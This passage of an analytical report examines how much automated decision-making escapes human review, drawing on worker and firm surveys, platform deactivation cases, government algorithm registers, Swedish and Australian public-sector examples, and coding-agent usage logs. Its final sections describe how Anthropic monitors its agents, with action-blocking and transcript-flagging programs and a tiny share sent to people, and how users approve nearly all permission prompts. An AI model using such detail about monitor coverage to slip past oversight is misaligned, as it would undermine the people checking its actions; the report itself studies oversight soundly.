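Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues describe their questions as covering systems that do a manager's work "with little or no human input", which would be close to fully automated decision-making. But the printed questions don't include that phrase. Workers are asked whether shifts are "automatically allocated to you via a device", and a phone or an app counts as a device. A cashier whose manager writes the rota by hand and publishes it in an app could reasonably say yes.

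Eurofound uses stricter wording, asking whether a program *determines* when people work. Its 10% is less than half the JRC's 24% for nearly the same practice, although the two surveys agree fairly well on tasks (18% and 21%). The gap may arise because many employees receive their shifts through software but know or assume that a person chose them. The 10% is therefore the better starting point for estimating how often software sets working hours alone, though it is probably still too high. Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which also includes the self-employed, counts people who say that a program monitors their performance "to a large or some extent", and "some extent" can include cases where a manager is also involved.

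In the OECD survey, 60% of managers whose firms used the tools said the quality of their own decisions had improved, partly because they had more information and more autonomy to decide. This is consistent with software that advises managers rather than replacing them, but it is weaker evidence about decisions that no longer reach a manager, since managers were judging the ones they still make. In addition, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27% couldn't follow the software's logic, which makes it hard to know when to overrule a decision, even if they are able to.

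To estimate the automated share of decisions from data on tool use, we would need to know what fraction of decisions the tool makes without human review. Let *A* be the share of employees whose shifts go through the software, and *f* the fraction of those shifts that no manager reviews. If everyone has the same number of shifts, the automated share is *A* × *f*. With the JRC's 24% for *A*, that share could be anywhere from zero to 24%. Workers can't observe *f*, and none of the published figures above measures it. These surveys also don't ask whether software has dismissed anyone.

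### Drivers and couriers

Full automation is most plausible on gig platforms, where an app may match a driver with a passenger in seconds. Yet general surveys show only a small difference between platform workers and workers overall. In EU-OSHA's *Use of digital technologies in the workplace*, for each of four questions about automatic allocation, ratings, instructions and supervision, 28% to 31% of platform workers said yes, compared with 25% to 27% of all workers.

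Most platform workers have another main job, so their answers to the EU-OSHA survey may not describe their platform work. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that 2.9% of workers had earned money through a platform in the past year, and that it was the main job for only about a fifth of them. EU-OSHA asked about "the organisation where you work", so a teacher who also delivers meals through a platform may well have answered about the school. Platform workers also include freelance translators and programmers, whose clients choose them.

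A survey of platform workers gives much higher figures. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) summarises research by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority on people who work remotely through online platforms. Three quarters reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance. These figures measure monitoring, though, and a platform can record everything a freelancer does while leaving the decisions to a client.

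There is less evidence on *deactivation*, the platforms' word for closing or suspending a worker's account. The JRC asked platform workers how they receive tasks and payment but not whether they had lost access to an account. The Asian Law Caucus and the drivers' group Rideshare Drivers United surveyed 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in California for *Fired by an App* (2023). About two thirds had been deactivated at least once. Drivers with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey by a campaign group, so two thirds is probably well above the rate for all drivers.

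Thirty percent of the deactivated drivers said the company gave them no explanation. Even a detailed explanation doesn't show drivers whether a person made the decision, because software can fill in a template. With a good sample, a survey of drivers can measure how often accounts are closed, but only the platform knows whether a person closed them.

When drivers challenged Uber in the Netherlands in 2020, the company said it had closed their accounts only after manual reviews by a specialist team. A court checked that claim, but outsiders can seldom check what platforms say about human review.

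### The Uber and Ola rulings

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, with support from a British drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. Uber had accused them of fraud and closed their accounts after its software detected suspicious patterns in their use of the app. The drivers argued that the closures were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's description of its manual reviews and ruled against the drivers.

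On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewing employees had. The court was in effect asking for evidence that the review was effective, rather than an assurance that employees had taken part.

The court ruled that Uber had failed to prove that its employees really assessed the cases. It did not find that nobody had looked at them, as the campaigners' term "robo-firing" suggests. The drivers were a handful of people who had chosen to sue, so the case can't be used to estimate what share of Uber's deactivations were automated. It does show that a company may be unable to support its claim of human review when asked for details. The ICO reached a similar view of British employers who thought their managers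 were deciding which applicants to reject.

The court ruled the same day on what the companies had to tell drivers about everyday decisions. It treated Uber's systems for allocating rides and setting fares as automated decision-making that significantly affected drivers. Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company then operating in Britain, had to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores. These systems make far more decisions than deactivation does, and nobody seriously claims an employee reviews each ride offer before a driver sees it.

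### The Platform Work Directive

Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The directive's rules on algorithms cover self-employed platform workers as well as employees. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and platforms may not punish them for doing so.

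Article 11 also requires platforms to give workers written reasons when an automated system takes or supports a decision to suspend their account or withhold their pay. The platform must give these reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Software may still allocate jobs and set pay without a person approving each decision, as long as the platform oversees the system and explains individual decisions.

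The requirement of a human decision creates the same measurement problem as American laws that allow only doctors to issue medical refusals. Platforms' records will list a person as responsible for every suspension, however little attention that person gave it. Platforms that used to suspend accounts automatically will appear to have suddenly restored human review, and some may really have done so.

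The Directive's other duties could produce more useful data. Platforms could count suspensions from the written reasons they issue, and challenges and reversals from requests for review. They must also regularly tell the authorities how many people work through them, which could serve as the denominator for a suspension rate. If a platform with 50,000 couriers issued 2,000 suspensions in a year, reviewed 400 and reversed 120, it would have suspended the equivalent of 4% of its workforce and reversed 30% of the cases it reviewed. As with appeals against deleted posts, the reversal rate would apply only to reviewed cases, not to all suspensions, but a platform whose reviewers never reversed anything would deserve a closer look.

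The Directive has no public database like the one for content moderation, so this information will not be available in one place. Platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years. They must give these evaluations to workers' representatives and, on request, to workers and national authorities. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. It takes effect for platforms mainly through those national laws, so comparable records can start only when each country's law applies, and a country that is late will have a shorter series.

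## Government algorithm registers and agency decision counts

Several governments now publish lists of the software they use to handle people's cases. These *algorithm registers* describe the systems but rarely give the number of decisions each one makes. Sweden's audit office has counted decisions, and at the 13 agencies that answered its survey, software made 82% of them in 2019 without an official looking at the case.

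### One entry in the Dutch register

New healthcare providers in the Netherlands fill in a form, which goes to the health inspectorate. There, a system called NiZo uses a decision tree of fixed rules to help inspectors decide which providers to look at first. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register has an entry for NiZo, with this summary card:

| Field | Content for NiZo |
|---|---|
| Description | A decision tree helps prioritise new healthcare providers |
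| Last change | 16 April 2026 |
| Publication standard | 1.0 |
| Publication category | Impactful algorithms |
| Impact assessment | DPIA (a data protection impact assessment) |
| Status | In use |

None of these fields shows whether a person makes the decision. An algorithm that is labeled "impactful" or has had an impact assessment might run with full human review or with none. The full entry behind each card has a free-text field for human intervention, where the agency describes how staff check or correct the output.

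Even a good answer in a register can leave it unclear whether a person reviews every case. NiZo only ranks providers, but people may never examine those at the bottom of the list, like the low-ranked job applicants whose files recruiters never open.

The Algorithm Register's entry for a municipality's number-plate cameras is more helpful. It describes an algorithm that checks whether each vehicle is allowed in a pedestrian zone and passes on a picture if it is not. Software alone apparently clears the permitted vehicles, and a person may look at the rest. Anyone counting the Dutch systems that make decisions without human review has to interpret descriptions like this one, and two careful readers could easily disagree.

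### Four registers compared

The British equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). It has free-text fields for human decisions and review, and for how often and how widely staff use the tool. The frequency-of-use field is the closest thing to a decision count in the four registers, but an agency can fill it in without giving a number.

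American federal agencies list their AI use cases each year for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They label a use *high-impact* if a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or safety rests mainly on the AI's output, so the label can cover decisions that an official makes. The 2024 form also included a question, for the most sensitive uses, about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement.

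Canadian departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. Departments report on this questionnaire whether the automation is full or partial, which makes it the clearest of the four on this point. The assessment also assigns each system an impact level from I to IV, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. A department with a high-level system therefore has a reason to describe its automation as partial.

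| Register | Who must file | Entries | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Government bodies, under policy and ministries' deadlines | 675 (January 2025), 1,450 (June 2026) | Free text |
| UK | Central departments, with other bodies to follow | 59 (May 2025), 125 (April 2026) | Free text |
| US | Federal agencies, with exemptions for defence and intelligence | About 700 (2023), 2,133 (2024), 3,611 (2025) | High-impact label and questions on safeguards |
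| Canada | Federal departments, before launch | A few dozen in all | Full or partial automation |

None of the four governments publishes the share of its entries that report fully automated decisions. The closest thing to a coded set is AI Analytics' unofficial site, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which sorts the American entries for 2025. It counts 445 high-impact uses, with a stated appeal process in only 16 entries. Most agencies left the safeguard questions blank, so it is unclear whether the other uses offer an appeal. For Britain, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gathers 136 records from 73 public bodies in one place, which would make coding them for human review fairly easy.

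### Why the number of entries grows

The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 1,034 Dutch entries in July 2025 and 1,450 in June 2026, a rise of 40%. Much of that rise probably came from registration deadlines. The infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat) told its units to register at least one impactful algorithm in 2025 and the rest by 2026. The economic affairs ministry (Ministerie van Economische Zaken) set a similar timetable ending in March 2026, and the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) set a deadline of July 2026. A ministry following such a plan would report rapid growth even if it had introduced no new software.

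British filing followed the same pattern. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that 53 of the 59 records published by then dated from the previous 12 months, after filing became compulsory for central departments.

The measured growth in US federal AI use cases depends partly on which 2024 total is used. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compares 3,611 use cases with 1,757 a year earlier, an increase of 105%. FedScoop puts the final 2024 total at 2,133, which lowers the increase to 69%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* reports that only 1,818 of the 3,611 were in operation or on trial.

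Tracking a fixed group of agencies gives a better idea of how much of the earlier growth was real. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from the US government's audit office, GAO, covers 11 agencies whose entries rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The total for all agencies rose from about 700 to 2,133 over the same year, so entries from the other agencies rose from about 130 to about 1,000. Better reporting is a much likelier explanation for an eightfold increase in one year than new software.

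### Missing entries

Auditors have found large gaps in government algorithm registers and inventories. In 2024, 70 central government bodies reported 433 AI systems to the Netherlands Court of Audit, and only 5% of these were in the public register. In the United States, a December 2023 GAO audit found that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had filed incomplete or inaccurate data. Britain's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January, nearly a year after the government announced that it would require them.

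The Dutch tax administration had dealt with 39 of the 84 algorithms it had identified for registration, according to the Dutch finance ministry. It grouped some together, so the 39 algorithms became 35 entries. Grouping is sensible for readers, but it means that even a complete register wouldn't give a reliable count of systems.

The number of register entries per Dutch municipality probably reflects how diligently officials fill in the forms. It varies too much for software use to be the main explanation. Amsterdam has 69 entries and Utrecht has 45, while Maastricht has joined the register but published nothing. The small municipality of Asten has 13 entries, and Breda, with roughly ten times as many residents, has two.

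Some gaps in the registers follow from the reporting rules. The British government promised records for every tool its departments had identified by March 2025. According to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, it kept that promise by the end of the year, but the promise didn't cover the departments' associated public bodies. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), American agencies only have to certify that certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial software exist, rather than list each one, unless a use is high-impact.

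That exception makes the high-impact label important, and agencies apply it themselves. In April 2026 they had to make high-impact uses meet minimum safeguards or stop them. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that deadline and some removed the label. An agency might have had a good reason, such as realising that the AI's output wasn't the main basis for a decision. Still, a fall in the number of high-impact uses would be weak evidence that officials had resumed making decisions previously left to software.

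### Sweden's count of decisions

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) avoids most of these problems by counting decisions. The 13 agencies it covers made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Of these, 137 million went through at least partly automated processes, and software made 121 million without an official's involvement. The automated share was 82% of all decisions and 88% of those in the automated processes. None of the decisions used AI.

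The 82% excludes decisions by municipalities and by agencies that automate nothing. According to the full Swedish-language report, Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), the office looked at about 70 agencies, questioned 20 and surveyed the 14 that said they automated decisions. The totals are estimates, because the agencies don't normally compile them.

Riksrevisionen's report also shows how averaging across systems can give the wrong share of automated decisions. The agencies had 112 automated processes, and on average software decided 69% of the cases in each. The auditors concluded that officials decide nearly a third of all cases. But that average gives each process equal weight, however many cases it handles. Of the 137 million cases, 121 million were fully automated, so officials decided about 12%.

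A register would list income tax and learner's driving permits as one entry each, but Swedish tax software made about six million fully automated decisions in 2019, roughly 30 times as many as the permit software. Agencies automated 13 of the 112 processes before 2000 and 97 afterwards, so a chart of register entries would rise most steeply this century. A chart of automated decisions would start rising earlier, because the older processes generally handle more decisions each.

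### Three Swedish series

The Swedish National Audit Office, Riksrevisionen, asked three agencies for earlier figures. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, has since published newer figures for parental benefit, which it pays to parents who stay home with a child.

| Year | Parental benefit | Income tax | Learner's permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 28% | – | over 50% |
| 2015 | – | 86.9% | over 50% |
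| 2018 | – | 88.4% | over 50% |
| 2019 | 56% | 89.7% | 56% |
| Reported October 2025 | just over 70% | – | – |
| Reported March 2026 | about 74% | – | – |

Parental benefit has changed most. The share of cases that officials decide fell from 72% in 2014, the first year of automation, to about 26% in the latest report. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the early ones are shares of decisions and the later ones are shares of incoming applications. Försäkringskassan also says in *En verksamhet och en ekonomi i balans* (2026) that it has no settled definition of its automation rate. These differences seem too small to explain a fall of 46 points.

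The last two readings are less useful for judging how fast the share has risen recently. Försäkringskassan's *Kraftsamling i verksamheten* (2025) is dated October but still describes a software release from that April as something that should raise the share, so its "just over 70%" may date from early 2025. The rise to 74% may then have taken a year rather than five months.

As automation grew, the number of cases per official working on parental benefit stayed about the same, although the cases left to officials were probably harder. Decisions on the benefit rose from 2.6 million in 2014 to 3.3 million in 2019, but the number left to officials fell from about 1.9 million to 1.5 million, or by 22%. The number of officials fell by 19%.

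The human share of income tax decisions fell more slowly, from 13.1% in 2015 to 10.3% in 2019, and software might have had little to do with it. The share of people filing electronically rose from 69% in 2014 to 83% in 2019, and the tax agency estimates that paper returns contain five times as many basic errors as electronic ones. If paper returns also need an official five times as often, the switch alone would have cut the human share by a quarter, which is more than the actual fall of about a fifth. The move away from paper could therefore account for the whole change, as with American health insurance claims.

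The share for learner's permits has stayed above 50% since measurement began in 2012. Transport officials told the auditors they could automate more, for example by letting the system clear medical conditions that don't disqualify someone from driving. They lacked the money to reprogram it.

### Who gets a refusal from software

In Sweden, an official decides any application for parental benefit that the automated system can't approve, so none of the refusals are automated. The permit system doesn't refuse applicants on the merits either, but it can dismiss an application without human review if a document, such as an eye test, is missing. The number of these dismissals has grown.

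The figures overstate how much officials review. Officials are supposed to resolve only the problem that stopped the system, such as an unclear insurance status, not review the whole case. They can then return the file to the system, which issues the decision. Some officials found the system hard to trust and repeated its checks. The auditors recorded this as duplicated work, though it may have been the only time anyone read the whole application.

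The auditors were more worried that the three agencies rarely checked whether fully automated decisions had been correct, and did too little manual checking of cases with a high risk of fraud or error. Sweden therefore has good data on how many decisions are automated, but much poorer data on how many of those are wrong.

### How far automation goes in Swedish social insurance

The newest report from Försäkringskassan gives a figure for almost every benefit it runs:

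| Benefit | Decided entirely by software |
|---|---|
| State dental support | about 99% |
| Parental benefit | about 74% |
| Temporary parental benefit, mainly for care of a sick child | about 70% |
| Support for people in job programmes | about 70% |
| Payments for personal assistance | about 50% |
| Entitlement to personal assistance | handled manually |
| Long-term sickness compensation | handled manually |
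| Maintenance support for separated parents | handled manually |

The automated share of the job programme payments rose by about 20 percentage points in 2024, and software began handling payments for personal assistance in 2023. Officials still review contested decisions and decide whether someone is disabled enough to qualify for personal assistance.

The agency doesn't expect to automate the rest quickly. It says it has already automated the high-volume benefits and that outdated computer systems limit what it can do next. Sweden's social insurance inspectorate reached a similar view, according to Försäkringskassan's *Automatisering och AI i socialförsäkringen* (2026), and warned that politicians may expect more automation than the rules and the available data allow. Försäkringskassan's staff has grown alongside automation, with about 1,100 more employees in January 2026 than a year earlier,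 mostly in case handling.

Even these statistics may not be comparable over time, because what an agency counts can change. When Försäkringskassan moved its housing supplement to a new system in 2025, its case counts began to include recalculations that software had always done. The number of incoming cases jumped, and the automated share would appear to rise across that date, although the agency was handling cases much as before.

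### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed officials from a step where they had gathered evidence. The welfare agency, Centrelink, had long compared the income people declared each fortnight with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. Before the scheme, a mismatch only opened a case. Officials pursued about 20,000 cases a year and could ask an employer for payslips before calculating a debt.

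From 2016, software sent people letters with instructions to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't produce old payslips, the software spread their annual income evenly across the year, calculated a debt from the result and issued a demand for repayment. At its height, the scheme opened about 20,000 cases a week.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then spent six months on benefits with no earnings. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The software would therefore count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly.

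Australia had automated the choice of cases, the calculation and, for many people, the decision that they owed money. Officials had sometimes used averaging before the scheme began, but the scheme removed their routine chance to notice when an answer made no sense. Recipients now had to find the evidence themselves, and some had to track down payslips from years before.

Human involvement returned in stages. Centrelink made its staff easier to reach in 2017 but kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019. In 2020, the government agreed to refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme was unfair and illegal.

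A register would have given little warning, because the scheme would have appeared as one entry whether it opened 20,000 cases a year or 20,000 a week. A yearly count of debts, split by whether an official had checked the income evidence, would have shown the change almost immediately.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch officials kept the final decision throughout the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 its benefits office used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no explanation of the score, and that the model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

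Only the choice of whom to examine was automated. Officials stopped the payments and demanded the money back, often a full year's benefit over a small paperwork mistake. Some of the worst cases began with investigations that officials themselves had opened into childminding agencies. A count of repayment demands would therefore put the automated share close to zero.

Review of the flagged applications was nonetheless weak. Officials knew that a model had selected a file but not why, so they were likely to look for faults in it. The office also read the law as requiring full repayment, which in practice left officials little authority to treat small errors more leniently.

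The benefits office stopped using the model in 2019, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Caseworkers have since gone back through parents' files one by one, years after the original decisions took effect. The Dutch Ministry of Finance planned for the benefits office to publish its current algorithms in the register in 2026, a year later than the tax administration.

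## Firm surveys and usage logs on AI systems that act alone

Swedish agencies' software made 121 million decisions alone in 2019, none of them using AI. Fixed rules were enough for a tax return or a learner's permit, but they are much less useful for a complaint, a contract or a medical letter, which somebody has to read and interpret. Since about 2024, companies have given some of this work to language models, and increasingly to *AI agents*, programs that carry out a task over many steps. An agent handling a refund might read the customer's email, look up the order, check the returns policy and send the money.

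No public database counts the decisions that AI agents make. The evidence on human review comes from surveys of firms about their own systems and from logs of what users did. Most surveyed firms say they keep agents under close control. The logs come almost entirely from software development, where many users soon stop approving each step.

### The Bank of England and FCA surveys

The closest thing to a repeated official measure is a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026.

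In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported on their AI *use cases* (separate applications, such as a fraud filter or a chatbot). Of these, 55% involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of that 55% were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions by itself but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous.

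Large banks weigh heavily in these percentages because they have more use cases. The typical large international bank had 49, compared with nine at the typical firm, so it counted more than five times as much. The firms rated 62% of their use cases as low in importance, but these systems may still make many decisions.

The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. They reported four levels of autonomy:

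| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The 2% is probably two of the 105 firms, since one would round to 1% and three to 3%. Even if the firms were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

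The 2% figure, which news coverage has concentrated on, is a poor estimate of how many firms let agents make decisions without human review. For example, if an agent pays any expense claim under £50 and nobody looks at the claim first, the payment is a fully automated decision. The firm would still report it in the 46% group, because the agent acts within predefined rules. Conditional autonomy also implies that the agent takes some actions without approval. Firms could report several levels, so the share with at least one agent above decision support lies between 46% and 70%. Some of those firms may still have people check every action, since the wording doesn't rule it out.

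Few firms use agents where a mistake would directly hurt a customer. No more than 9% used them, or expected to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Automated customer messages were more common, at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned uses. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 that relays the Financial Times.

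### Why 2% and 2% are not the same number

The 2% figure for 2024 is a share of use cases and the 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, so the match between them doesn't show that nothing has changed.

If 100 firms have 20 use cases each and 2% of the 2,000 use cases are fully autonomous, those 40 could be spread across 40 firms, so that 40% of firms have a fully autonomous system, or concentrated in two firms, so that only 2% do. The 2024 result is compatible with either, so the share of firms with such a system could have fallen steeply by 2026, stayed level or risen.

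The questions also covered different software. In 2024 firms reported on all AI, including the statistical models that banks have long used to score risks. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the most common type and accounted for 32% of use cases. A gradient boosting model that blocks suspicious card payments by itself would count as fully autonomous in the 2024 survey. It probably wouldn't count as an agent in 2026, even if it still blocked the same payments.

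The surveys consistently report the share of responding firms that use AI, which rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. The regulators warn that changes in respondents and scope limit the comparison between years. The share measures adoption, not how many decisions people review.

### Other surveys of firms

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 organizations connected with 151 jurisdictions, including 352 financial firms; the rest were AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 52% were adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% past that stage. These stages describe how widely a firm has deployed agents, so a bank could count as advanced by giving every employee an agent that drafts memos, even if no agent decided anything.

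When its respondents ranked the risks of AI, 60% of traditional financial institutions named the loss of human oversight, compared with 42% of regulators. The firms may worry more because they are closer to the problem. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance singles out software engineering, the industry's most mature use of AI, where it thinks the volume and speed of AI-written code make manual review increasingly ineffective. The Centre did not measure this effect, but the logs discussed below support its view to some extent.

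A survey from S&P Global's 451 Research that asked more directly about automated decisions found that 46% of organizations use AI for *decision optimization* (Roy, 2026). This means software works out the best choice under given limits, such as how much stock to order on a fixed budget. In the most common set-up, AI only informs the decision. Fewer, 22%, had a fully automated deployment that ran "with minimal or no routine human involvement".

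The same survey found that 36% of enterprises automated financial transactions from end to end. These companies would seem to have fully automated deployments, so the share reporting such deployments should be at least 36%, not 22%. The two percentages may have different bases, or respondents may not have counted routine payments as decision optimization. The 22% is therefore uncertain even as a count of companies.

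Trust is the only measure Roy can compare over time. In 2023, a quarter of enterprises fully trusted their own AI's predictions. By 2026, 17% did. Roy takes this as a sign that companies will keep people involved. That may be right, but companies can automate a decision without fully trusting the software, particularly if mistakes are cheap to reverse. For example, a company that refunds a few customers by mistake may still save money by not checking refunds.

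Survey answers vary widely with the wording of the question. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, which comes to about 58% of all the firms.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | 105 UK financial firms | Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
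| 451 Research | Organizations using or considering AI | A fully automated decision optimization deployment | 22% |
| Cambridge | 352 financial firms worldwide | Agents beyond the pilot stage | 23% |
| Bank of England and FCA | The same 105 | Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Financial firms | Agents with some autonomy | about 58% |

The 2% and the 58% can both be right, because an agent that files an email without asking has autonomy, but few people would call it broad. Like NAIC's surveys of insurers, all five rows count companies, and none gives the share of decisions that people review.

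### What users of a coding agent let through

Usage logs record what people did, so they don't depend on how a survey question is worded. The most detailed public ones come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer can ask it to fix a bug, and it reads the files, edits them and runs commands to test the result. Until August 2026, it asked permission before each action by default, but users could approve whole classes of action in advance or turn the prompts off.

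Anthropic studied how often AI agents acted alone in early 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among users who had had roughly 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong. This is still oversight, but it lets actions take effect before anyone examines them. A user can usually stop an agent in time when it is halfway through editing a file, but not when it has just emailed a customer.

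The rise from 20% to 40% could have causes other than growing trust. Anthropic cautions that people may be adjusting the default settings to their taste as they learn the product (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the Greek Courier's 2026 reprint of the study). People who find the tool unreliable may also stop using it before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

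The comparison is also by users' experience rather than by date. An influx of new users could lower the overall rate even if no group had become more careful. Changes in mix distort the totals for online platforms in the same way.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* tracks over time how long Claude works before it stops. Among the longest-running sessions, this nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across releases of new models, so better models probably don't explain all of it. In longer runs, Claude does more work between the points where a person might check it, but a user can watch a long run from start to finish, and the logs don't record which users did.

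### Approvals that are nearly automatic

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them, but Anthropic thinks many people were clicking without reading.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they evidently do object when the question is worth their time. Someone who reads a plan closely and then lets all 60 commands run may review the work more effectively than someone who clicks "approve" 60 times, but a count of approved steps would rank the second person higher.

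Many users had stopped seeing most of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 20% and 40% to show a trend, because a session that begins with prompts on may still need no manual approval.

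On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A second program now checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous, and a person sees a prompt only in some cases. This may well be safer, but a check by software is not human review. The share of sessions without step-by-step approval must have jumped that month because of the new default, regardless of what users thought of the agent, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

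The bigger difficulty is deciding what these logs count. Running a test or renaming a file is not a decision in the way that refusing a loan is. A team at Adobe has an agent build pricing pages in auto mode, and engineers then review the finished change. If they review it properly before the page goes live, the share of changes published without human review is zero, even though no one approved the individual steps. Human review now comes at the end of the process, where there is much more to read. At Anthropic itself, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

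### What it means that Claude "led" 26% of research

Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It published the figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. "Led" means AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work Anthropic measured, but reached AL5 in none of it.

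Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a tree with 378 categories in the finest tier. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned the level.

A separate copy of Claude rated Claude's part in the work, which helps, but both copies could share a tendency to overrate AI's part. The scale also makes change look more sudden than it is. If Claude's part in a task grows steadily, the task adds nothing to the 26% until Claude goes from collaborating to leading, and then it counts in full. Many tasks may have been just below that threshold in February. The rise of 25 points in six months is still striking, but Claude's contribution to the work probably grew more gradually.

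An outside assessment by the non-profit evaluator METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees, gives the estimate some support. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimates also don't measure how closely people checked the research.

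"Supervision" here could mean that an engineer read every line Claude produced or only looked at the final chart. The AL4 rating doesn't distinguish between the two, so the 26% is not the share of tasks done without human review. It could include tasks in which a person checked everything before use, and the other 74% could include many individual actions that nobody checked.

Anthropic reports that its agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, mostly small ones such as which command to run. A program checked actions before they ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another program checked transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which roughly the 50 most serious, or one in 2,000, went to a person.

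Staff also see the work of agents they run themselves, so those 50 transcripts are not the only human review. But in the company's safety monitoring, people examine only a tiny share of decisions, which software selects, usually after the agents have acted. People could hardly review all of the billion decisions made each month. At one second each, that would take about 280,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 1,700 people.

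### Surveys against logs

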